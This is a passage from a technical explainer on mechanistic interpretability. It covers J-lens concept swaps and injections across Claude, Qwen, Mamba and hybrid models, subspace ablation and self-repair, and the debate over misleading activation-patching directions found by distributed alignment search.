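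If the linear explanation were complete, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer should work at the same depth. In tests over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to represent the intermediate but not yet the answer in those earlier layers. The comparison covers only trials where the swap succeeded, so it can't rule out the linear explanation for every prompt.

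An arithmetic example is stronger evidence. Sonnet 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with 21 and 42 as intermediate results, and the researchers replaced each separately with 63. Replacing 42 made the model's top prediction 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 made it 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the vector for 63 merely carried an answer with it, both replacements should have given the same answer. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also worked, giving 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

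In the same sum, swapping out the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. Swapping out the 7 made the implied answer much more likely, but 49 remained the most likely. The researchers also checked the timing in Opus 4.5 with difference-in-means vectors, which don't depend on the lens. Adding the difference between two intermediate values changed the answer around 71% of the way through the model for the first intermediate and 79% for the second, the same depths at which they had appeared in the lens.

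Like the readouts, ordinary J-lens swaps are limited to words of one token. Swapping "tch", the first fragment of "Tchaikovsky", for "beeth" did not work, but swapping the template-lens vectors for the two composers did. The model then answered "German" instead of "Russian" when asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the reverse swap had the reverse effect on a Beethoven question. Over 112 pairs, J-lens swaps succeeded much less often when the intermediate had several tokens, while template-lens swaps remained effective.

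### One edit, several questions

If many components read the same vector, a single swap should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the model's activations on prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent. The same edit made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question.

The full experiment used four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, with four kinds of question for each category. Every ordered pair of words within a category served as source and target for each question, giving 192 trials. The swap produced the target's answer in 76 trials, and a double-strength swap did so in 101.

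The average combines very different results across categories. Swapping countries worked on 42 of 48 trials at normal strength, while swapping number words worked on none of 48. Swapping months worked some of the time, and swapping animals rarely did. The experiment gives good evidence of a shared format for countries but does not establish one for concepts in general.

Most failures occurred when the source concept was only weakly present before the edit. The researchers measured its presence by the cosine similarity between the unedited activation and the concept's J-lens vector, and this predicted success well. The similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words. A weak source is expected to make the swap less effective because the edit has size $(c_s - c_t)$ times the length of $v_t - v_s$. If the activation contains 0.2 of the source and 0.1 of the target, the swap moves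 it only a tenth as far as in the example with 2 and 1. In many failed trials, the model kept its original answer while the target's answer appeared further down the list. This pattern and the gain from doubling the strength both suggest that the edit was in the right direction but too small.

For small numbers, one possible explanation is that the model handles them outside the J-space. Another is that it stores them along directions that the J-lens vectors for number words don't match. Some number swaps do work, including those of 21 and 42. In the line-width test described earlier, a swap that mapped the forties to the sixties changed the model's answer about a line's length from "46" to "65". When the model was asked which letter the number starts with, the same swap changed its answer from "F" to "S", but it didn't move the model's own line breaks. The readout contained number words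 for both questions, so success seems to depend at least partly on whether the number is in the J-space.

### Injecting a concept

A swap needs a concept to replace, whereas an *injection* only adds a J-lens vector, to test whether the model can report a concept that the text never suggested. In the injected-concept experiment on Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues noticed that when they started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant" even without an injection. "Elephant" also ranked high in the readout at the comma after "If so" in the user's message.

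This suggested that the model was reading from the J-space at those earlier positions, so the researchers added one J-lens vector at every token of the user's message. In most trials the model named the injected concept, such as "lightning". It did so only when it reached the point in its reply where it named the thought, so the vector was not simply making it say the word as soon as possible.

The design tests whether the model can retrieve an inserted concept when prompted for one. The supplied opening already states that there is a thought to name, so success does not show that the model would detect the inserted concept unprompted.

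### Does the rest of the activation do the same job?

Showing that the J-space is privileged takes more than a successful swap. A researcher also has to edit the information about the same concept that the activation contains outside the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues first did this for verbal reports. To build a vector for each concept without the lens, they recorded the activation just before the reply to a prompt such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a non-negative combination of 16 J-lens vectors (the J-space part) and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. But in the experiment where the model names a sport or an animal, swapping the J-space parts brought the target into the top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders. When injected, the J-space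 part produced nearly as many correct reports as pure J-lens vectors, while the remainder produced few even at several times the strength.

Because the researchers rescaled all edits to the same size, the test shows that the J-space part has more effect per unit of length, but not how much each part contributes in an ordinary activation. The J-space part has 6.5% of the vector's squared length, so it is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector. At their natural sizes, the J-space edit would have changed the activation much less than the edit using the remainder. Some of the J-space part's advantage per unit of length also follows from how the lens is built, as with the high gain of J-lens vectors.

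The researchers also repeated the remainder edits while holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their unedited values at every layer and position. The remainder's effect fell to zero for swaps and almost to zero for injections. They conclude that the remainder's small effect had passed through the J-space. For verbal reports, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because near the output a word's J-lens vector almost coincides with the direction that makes the model say the word. Holding that coordinate fixed would therefore block nearly any route to saying it.

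Two-hop questions avoid much of this problem because the researchers edit a different word from the one the model must say. For each intermediate, they averaged activations over prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. The J-space part, now made of 25 J-lens vectors, accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of the variance.

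| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap (90 prompts) |
| --- | --- |
| J-lens vectors of the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The remainder redirected the answer on more than a quarter of prompts, but most of that effect disappeared when the intermediate could not re-enter the J-space. This suggests that later layers rebuild the concept from the remainder, write it into the J-space, and use it from there. Holding the coordinates for "China" fixed does not directly stop the model from saying "Beijing", although some of the 25 vectors might be for words close to the answer. This result is the best evidence so far that the J-space is privileged, but it covers only one task.

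The researchers also tested instructions instead of edits. They showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python, and did the same for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The instruction typically raised the imagined property's name in the readout by several standard deviations. A separate probe for the property, with its J-space part removed, moved by no more than about one standard deviation, whereas text that really had the property moved it by three to six. Imagining Python therefore does not make the model encode the code as Python throughout. However, the probe was derived from real examples, so the instruction could still cause other changes outside the J-space that the probe would miss.

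### Repeats on Qwen

Nanda reports that he and two collaborators tried the interventions on Qwen 3.6 27B, with mixed results. Swaps had a weak positive effect on verbal reports, and edits to multilingual prompts worked. Swaps on two-hop questions also seemed to work at first, but when the group compared them with swaps of the answer itself, the answer swaps did better, though the two were about equally effective on some prompts they looked at.

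This is the pattern the linear explanation predicts. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris. He still thinks the linear explanation is unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, where swapping the intermediate was clearly more effective than swapping the answer in the layers between the two. The Qwen experiment shows why every such study should include an answer swap as a baseline, since without it the two-hop result would have looked like a replication.

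Nanda also expects errors in the lens to harm edits more than readouts. If a J-lens vector only roughly matches the direction the model uses, subtracting it leaves some of the concept behind. Increasing the strength of the edit to compensate also increases the error.

Wang and Reid got higher success rates on the same model in an earlier paper, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which is mainly about models that run the same layers several times. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the target entered the top five on 85 of 124 verbal-report trials. The swap gave the right new answer on 47 of 90 two-hop prompts, and on 80 of 192 trials in the experiment with countries, months, animals and numbers, slightly more than Sonnet 4.5's 76. These figures come from the transfer formula, not the exchange. Nanda's objection still applies, because an intermediate swap that worked by pushing towards the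 answer would also count as a success.

### Repeats on Mamba and hybrid models

In September 2026, Wang and Reid extended the tests to Mamba models, which have a residual stream but no attention. Each block instead keeps a *recurrent state*, which it carries through the text and updates at every token. They fitted a J-lens to both the state and the residual stream. They tested three generations of Mamba with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, the transformer Pythia 2.8B, and Nemotron 3.5, a larger hybrid of Mamba and attention layers.

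They compared the exchange and the transfer with a third edit, *sign-guarded steering*:

$$h' = h + |v_s^\top h|\,(v_t - v_s).$$

The absolute value ensures that this edit always pushes from the source towards the target, even when the reading along the source is negative. The table gives results for editing the stream and state together, except in Pythia, where the edit applies to the stream alone.

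| Model | Verbal report: exchange | Transfer | Guarded | Two-hop, of 90: exchange | Transfer | Guarded | Correct before editing, of 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 61% | 100% | 75% | 5 | 9 | 2 | 19 |
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 100% | 96% | 6 | 11 | 4 | 20 |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 14% | 99% | 7 | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 97% | 93% | 6 | 14 | 0 | 27 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 21% | 94% | 100% | 15 | 31 | 1 | 49 |

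As controls for the exchange and for guarded steering, Wang and Reid used random directions matched to each edit's size at every layer and position. These random edits brought the target into the top five on fewer than 2% of verbal-report trials in every model. In a further control on Mamba-2's state, guarded steering succeeded on 258 of 335 trials, while the same push in reverse succeeded on none. The verbal-report results therefore depend on the edit's direction, not just its size.

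The two-hop results are much weaker. 5 to 7 successes is only a little better than random exchanges, which gave the requested answer on at most 2 of 90 prompts. One reason is that the smaller models could answer few of the questions even without an edit. Nemotron answered 49 correctly, and the transfer succeeded on 29 of those (59%). A low success rate in a weak model is therefore poor evidence that it lacks a J-space, since a model that can't recall how many legs an animal has or the capital of a country will fail regardless of the edit.

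When the exchange failed, the model usually kept its original first token. Wang and Reid edited the middle half of each network, so repeated exchanges may partly have cancelled one another. Guarded steering instead often made the model say the new concept itself, on 37 to 74 of the 90 prompts. Asked for Einstein's first name after a swap to Newton, all four models with a recurrent state answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac". An edit can therefore make a model say a word almost perfectly without making it reason with the concept. Wang and Reid list several possible causes, including a push that builds up over many layers, but their data don't show which of them apply.

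The transfer barely affected Mamba-2, unlike the other models. One entry of its residual stream is typically 128 times as large as the median entry, and the same entry gives many of its J-lens vectors a large shared component. When this component makes $v_s$ and $v_t$ nearly parallel, $v_t - v_s$ is short and the transfer hardly moves the activation. Wang and Reid suggest this explanation but have not confirmed it.

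The location of the edit also mattered. In Mamba-3, guarded steering of the state alone gave the requested answer on 16 prompts, one of which had already met the criterion without any edit. Steering the state and stream together gave it on none. In one question about an animal's nose, changing the concept from elephant to snake should change the answer to "tongue". Editing the state alone did so, but editing both produced "snake".

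Injections worked far better in the recurrent state than in the residual stream. With the start of the reply supplied, Nemotron's top prediction was the injected word on 93 of 99 trials when the vector was added to the state, and on none when it was added to the stream. Mamba-3 succeeded on 49 of 101 trials with the state and 6 with the stream. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 almost never named the word, and neither did the two transformers, Pythia (2 of 99) and Qwen (0 of 101). These open models have therefore not reproduced Sonnet 4.5's ability to report a concept injected into its residual stream. Differences in injection strength may explain part of the gap, because Gurnee and colleagues tried a range of strengths, while Wang and Reid used a single setting for the models they tested in September.

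## Deleting a subspace to see what depends on it

A successful swap shows that later layers use a concept's vector, but the task might not fail without that vector, because the model may hold the same information in another form. To find out, researchers delete the vector, or a whole subspace, and measure which tasks get worse. If a task's score drops more than it does under comparable deletions elsewhere, the task probably needs the information in that form. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the task may not need the information, the model may have a second copy, or later layers may make up for the loss.

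### Removing a concept completely

Deleting a probe's direction often leaves the concept decodable. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the two classes had means $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the best probe pointed along $(1, -0.9)$. After we project out that direction, the class means still differ along the remaining direction, and a new probe classifies 69% of cases correctly. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), a method from 2020, therefore trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. In this example it would remove both dimensions.

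LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from 2023, needs only one edit. For two classes whose means differ by $\delta$, in activations with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

The fraction measures how much of the concept is present, using the best probe's direction, and the edit subtracts that amount along the difference in means. In the example, $(h_1, h_2)$ becomes $(0.9h_2, h_2)$, which gives both classes the same mean. Once the means are equal, no linear probe can beat guessing, though a nonlinear one sometimes can.

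In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether a model uses a property. They removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and measured how much worse its word predictions got. How accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much word prediction depended on it.

### Choices that change the result

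Projecting out a direction sets the reading along it to zero, but zero may be an unusual value. If ordinary text gives readings around 5, a reading of zero can act as a strong signal. One alternative is to set the reading to its average $m$ over many texts, with $h \leftarrow h + (m - v^\top h)\,v$. Another, called *resample ablation*, replaces the reading with its value on a different text.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacements on one scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on a matching false one. If $m$ is now the midpoint of the pair, $\Delta$ is the other statement's value minus the current one, and $v$ is the number that the researcher inserts, the dose is

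$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the value for the opposite statement. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −4, which inserts a greatly exaggerated signal for "false" instead of just removing the signal for "true". Replacing the neuron's value with its overall mean is close to neutral on average but can be far from neutral for a single pair. For example, if the overall mean is 4 and a pair has values of 4.6 for the true statement and 4.4 for the false one, the dose for the true statement is −5.

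Later layers may restore deleted information, so researchers often delete it at every layer in a range. But deleting a concept can have different effects at different depths. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 63 sentences that hinted at a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre. They asked it either to name the country described or to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe. Deleting the "France" vector in the last part of the useful band (75–92% of depth) made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Deleting it in the first part (38–54%) hardly affected naming, so a test of naming alone would have made the early vector seem unimportant. But this deletion made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it should have avoided it. An equally large edit involving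 another concept of the same category had a much smaller effect.

Researchers can delete the same subspace at every token or choose new directions for each one. A fixed subspace suits a question about one variable, such as whether a statement is true. Choosing directions for each token can remove whatever is active there, but it may remove very many directions over a whole text, even if it removes only a few at each token.

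Finally, random directions are a weak control because deleting them changes the activation very little. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average 0.24% of an activation's squared length. The ten strongest directions from a large dictionary usually contain much more. A fairer control changes the activation by the same distance as the real deletion.

### Removing the strongest J-lens vectors

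Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-space as a whole by projecting out the ten J-lens vectors with the highest readings at each token position. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing those could simply stop the model from saying its answer. The light, medium and heavy settings all removed ten vectors and differed only in the range of layers they covered.

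Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answered almost all two-hop questions correctly, but heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. On ordinary documents, the ablation disturbed next-token predictions much less at most positions. Where it did change a prediction, the text remained fluent but lost some detail inferred from context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

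The researchers then ran a battery of fourteen tasks and compared the scores with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, without ablation.

| Result in Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no loss, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
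| Fell well below Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions (TriviaQA), multi-hop reasoning, translation, writing sonnets |
| Held up much better with written-out reasoning than with direct answers | School mathematics problems (GSM8K) |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can parse and classify text without much of its J-space, but needs it to build up abstract information from context and generate text from it. They explain the mathematics result the same way. A model that answers directly has to carry each intermediate number internally, but if it writes out an intermediate result such as "42", later positions can read that number from the text.

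The form of the answer may explain part of the pattern. On a multiple-choice question, the letters A to D are probably all among the ten most likely next tokens, so the ablation leaves every possible answer intact. In a translation or a sonnet, it does not remove the next word but can delete a word planned for three tokens later. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but performance dropped sharply only on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Exempting the most likely next tokens also helps written-out reasoning, because it protects each intermediate number as the model writes it. This explanation applies less to the two-hop result, because the intermediate concept is never part of the answer. Asking the same trivia questions with and without answer options would help test the explanation.

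In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest vectors only in layers at 38–54% of the model's depth while models described their stream of consciousness. The models still wrote coherently, but used far less language about experience and sounded more mechanical. Edits of the same size along other directions left the descriptions almost unchanged. The same loss occurred when the models described another person, such as someone waiting for dreaded news, and to some extent in stories. The ablation therefore affects descriptions of experience in general, not only a model's reports about itself.

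### Information that is readable but not used

Removing ten vectors at once cannot show which variable a task needed, so Gurnee and colleagues used coordinate swaps to identify it. If replacing a variable's value leaves the answer unchanged, the task does not depend on that copy of the variable.

In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations at the tokens of the accompanying question. Asked for the language, the model now answered "French". Asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. "Hola" became "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Over eight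 passages, answers about the language changed on essentially every trial, while continuation and detection of the inserted sentence hardly changed.

"Spanish" appeared in the lens readout about equally often in all the tasks, so the readout alone gave no reason to expect the difference. The experiment is good evidence that a variable can be readable and yet unused for a given task. But it shows only that continuation does not depend on the "Spanish" vector at the edited tokens. Continuation could still depend on the passage's language, because attention heads can read the Spanish words directly.

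The line-break experiment described earlier gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Across eleven passages, swapping the represented character count changed the count in the model's output but not where it broke its lines. But while the model was only continuing the text, the readout contained almost no number words, so there was little to swap and we would expect the line breaks to stay the same. The result still suggests that the model tracks line length without the J-lens vectors for numbers.

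### Later layers can compensate

Deletion can also make an important component look unimportant. GPT-2 small has three *name-mover* heads that help it complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the score difference between the right name and the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight other heads, previously identified as backups, make up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

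Researchers call this *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter language model by replacing the output of whole attention layers. Some later attention layers then raised the original answer's score more than before, and later MLP blocks, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot be the general cause of self-repair.

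In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They compared how much a head directly adds to the correct token's score with how much the score falls when they remove the head. If the head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the score rose after the deletion.

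They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to the normalisation before the output. Removing a head's contribution usually shortens the residual stream vector, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. If the correct token has a score of 15, a 2% increase in scale adds 0.3, enough to offset the loss of a head that contributed 0.3. How often the scale increases also depends on the kind of replacement. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero replacement increased the scale every time, mean replacement 98.75% of the time, and resampling 90.66% of the time.

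Gong and colleagues describe a backup head as dormant until the main heads fail. They look for backups by measuring how much the effect of deleting each head grows once the main heads are removed. This score identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. When they instead began by removing other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the search finds backups for the particular heads removed.

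Ahmad and colleagues disagree with this picture. They argue that the compensating parts already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and that deletion merely releases this opposition. In four open models that judged statements true or false, they varied the dose to one or two key neurons and measured the contribution $E$ of individual later directions to the answer. Within the natural range of activations, it roughly followed a straight line,

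$$E = a + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $a$ and $\gamma$ are constants for each direction (with a separate $a$ for true and for false statements). A direction with negative $\gamma$ is a *counterweight*, because it works against the answer while the main signal is strong and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron's contribution rose from −2.1 to +3.9 over the full range of doses.

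Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the effects at two doses in between, which we would not expect if a backup switched on suddenly. However, the test covers only one kind of question, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that another smooth curve could also fit. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, so it may not hold for every backup. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier estimate of 30%, because deleting a head's output shortens the stream, while inserting the opposite statement's value may not.

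In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related kind of opposition without deleting anything. In five of seven open model families, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. If a layer adds 1 unit of some direction and the next removes 0.3, deleting the first layer's output reduces the total by only 0.7 units, because the correction disappears too.

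All these studies deleted or changed the outputs of layers, heads or neurons. McGrath and colleagues left open whether models also repair features. The swaps on two-hop questions suggest that they can, since later layers seemed to rebuild a concept in the J-space from information outside it. Deleting a subspace at every layer in a range, as in the fourteen-task battery, removes the rebuilt copies within that range, but not copies that the chosen directions miss. So an unchanged score after a deletion is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the subspace.

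### Deletion can damage overlapping concepts

Deleting a subspace can also make it seem more important than it is. In the example from the first section, projecting out $u$ also lowered the reading along the overlapping direction $v$. If later layers read $v$ in that way, performance on a task that needs only $v$ will drop, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the task needs $u$. J-lens vectors are especially prone to this because many of them stand for related words. Ablating one word's vector can remove much of the reading for a closely related word, even if that word's own vector isn't ablated.

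Deleting several overlapping directions also requires care. With $h = (3, 1)$, the readings along $u$ and $v$ are 3 and 2.6. Subtracting both components at once gives $(-1.56, -1.08)$. The readings become −1.56 and −1.8, so the edit has reversed the concepts instead of removing them. Projecting out the subspace that $u$ and $v$ span brings both readings to zero.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) shows both the benefits and drawbacks of deleting a single word's direction in Minerva-7B, an Italian–English model. Davide and Collovà tested the model on 25 facts, using five ways of presenting a falsehood. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 facts when the question took it for granted, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" When the prompt asserted the falsehood more openly and then asked for the truth, the model made only one to four errors per version.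 In 25 of the 29 errors across all versions, the true answer was among the top ten words of a J-lens readout.

For those 25 prompts, they deleted the J-lens direction of the false word at every position and at each layer between 61% and 94% of the model's depth.

| Direction deleted | Answers corrected | Answers changed in any way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False word | 11 | 22 |
| Random | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
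| True word | 0 | 12 |

Two people judged the answers for the false word and the random direction without knowing which edit had produced each one. Of the other answers given after the false word was deleted, they classed 5 as partly corrected, 6 as unchanged and 3 as worse. An automatic word search found no corrections in the remaining two rows.

Deleting the false word's direction corrected eleven answers and the controls corrected none, which is good evidence that this direction was helping to keep the truth out of the answer. However, both controls are weak. Deleting a random direction usually removes very little of the activation, and matching its length to the real direction's doesn't change this, because length has no effect on a projection. Deleting the true word's direction disturbed more answers, but it could hardly have made the model state the truth. In a separate check on 116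 prompts that the model had answered correctly, this deletion removed the true word from 99 answers, one of which then said that "an Italian artist named Italian painter" had painted the Mona Lisa. A better control would delete the direction of a different word that is equally strong in the activation.

Davide and Collovà also trained a probe for truth that reached 77% accuracy at layer 10. Deleting its direction corrected no answers, and they take this as evidence that the model does not use the information the probe detects. But we would not expect removing a signal for truth to correct wrong answers, and deleting one probe direction can leave most of the information in place.

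In the three cases that got worse, the model gave a wrong but informative answer before the edit and did not answer the question after it. Davide and Collovà do not establish why. The edit may have damaged overlapping concepts, or the cause may be that the false word was also part of the question's subject. For example, if the edit removes "London", a model asked about the population of London may have little left to answer.

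## Edits that succeed for the wrong reason

In most of the swaps and deletions described so far, researchers chose the direction before they tested the edit. They can also train a direction until an edit along it produces a chosen answer, which can find variables that a probe or a lens would miss. But training rewards any edit that produces the chosen answer, including one that makes the model perform a computation it never performs on ordinary text.

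### Activation patching and distributed alignment search

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher stores one component's output on the first prompt, then substitutes it for that component's output on the second. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling locations.

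A component's output usually carries other information too, so researchers also patch single directions. For a unit vector $v$, patching activation $h_B$ from activation $h_A$ gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

The reading along $v$ now has its value from the other run, and everything perpendicular to $v$ stays the same.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the subspace to patch. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might implement, including an intermediate variable. For any two inputs, the algorithm predicts what the answer to the first would be if this variable took its value from the second. DAS rotates the network's activation on the first input, replaces a few of the rotated coordinates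 with those from the second, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network, to make the network's answers match the predictions. The share of answers that match is the *interchange accuracy*. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presented a later version, Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates to replace.

Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. Inputs $(1, 1)$ give hidden values $(0.60, 1.28)$, and inputs $(0, 1)$ give $(-0.34, 0.94)$. If the first hidden value stored the first input, copying 0.60 into the second run should change the output to "true", but the new sum is 1.54. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees recovers the inputs, and copying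 the first of those coordinates does change the output to "true".

In a harder task, a network had to judge whether the statements $w = x$ and $y = z$ were both true or both false. DAS found subspaces for the two inner comparisons with 100% interchange accuracy. It also scored 100% on a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another. There, it found a subspace for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer analysis showed that this subspace stored the identities of the two words instead of the relation between them, so even a perfect score can leave open what a subspace represents.

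### Waking an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised a more serious problem. Take an activation with two coordinates. Coordinate $a$ is 1 when some feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. Coordinate $b$ determines the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. The network's output therefore never depends on the feature. Now patch $(-1, 0)$ from $(1, 0)$ along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The readings along $v$ differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the result is

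$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The diagonal edit changes the output from 0 to 1, as if the network had used the feature. The output stays at 0 if we patch along $a$ alone, which gives $(1, 0)$, along $b$ alone, which leaves $(-1, 0)$, or replace the entire activation, which gives $(1, 0)$. The diagonal edit works because it writes part of the difference in $a$ into $b$. DAS would select this direction, since training only checks whether the output changes as predicted.

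Edits to an MLP block's hidden activation can succeed for the wrong reason. In GPT-2 small, the second matrix of each block maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. Activity in those dimensions usually still correlates with features in the residual stream, while other directions can produce any output that later layers read. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find a misleading direction in nearly every MLP block between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it.

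They tested this on the name task described earlier, where inhibition heads signal which name to avoid and mover heads read that signal. Earlier work had found that the MLP block in layer 8, between the two groups of heads, contributed little. They trained one direction in that block's hidden activation and another in the residual stream just after the layer. In the table, a reduction of more than 100% means that, after the edit, the model on average scored the wrong name higher than the right one.

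| What they patched | Reduction in the score difference between the names | Answers that switched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: only the part that can affect the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: entire hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part that three mover heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
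| Residual stream: entire activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the dimensions that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect in the MLP block, and patching the entire activation there slightly strengthened the original answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that the mover heads' attention was most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. When the researchers replaced the MLP block's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction that changed the answer, and its effect was even stronger. A successful patch in an MLP block is therefore poor evidence that the block learned anything about the task.

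Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when they patched facts in GPT-2 XL, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Other researchers had found that ROME, which changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP block's output weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. The patching result helps explain why. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits closely resemble edits along a single activation direction, and that these too depend on dimensions the block's output ignores. A successful edit in a layer is therefore not evidence that the layer stored the fact.

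### The reply, and how to tell the two cases apart

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They would have taken an interchange accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything. They argue that score differences can mislead because a fall in the correct answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues use score differences because several components often carry the same signal, so a component that accounts for half the effect matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

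Wu and colleagues also criticise the fact experiment for training each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may make the model output "Rome" whatever the prompt. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. The objection is fair for the fact experiment, but the name experiment did test on new names and sentence templates.

Wu and colleagues' most interesting objection is that removing the ignored dimensions can also make a good direction fail. They use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues that turns an input $x$ into hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third hidden value carries the signal, and patching it from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives an output of 5. The part of this direction that can affect the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and they calculate that patching with this part alone gives only 1.8.

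That figure depends on using a vector shorter than 1. With a unit vector, which the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes the check, so passing doesn't distinguish the two candidates. The network outputs only one number, so only one hidden direction affects it, and both candidates reduce to that direction. The check is more informative when the component's output has many dimensions, as in GPT-2.

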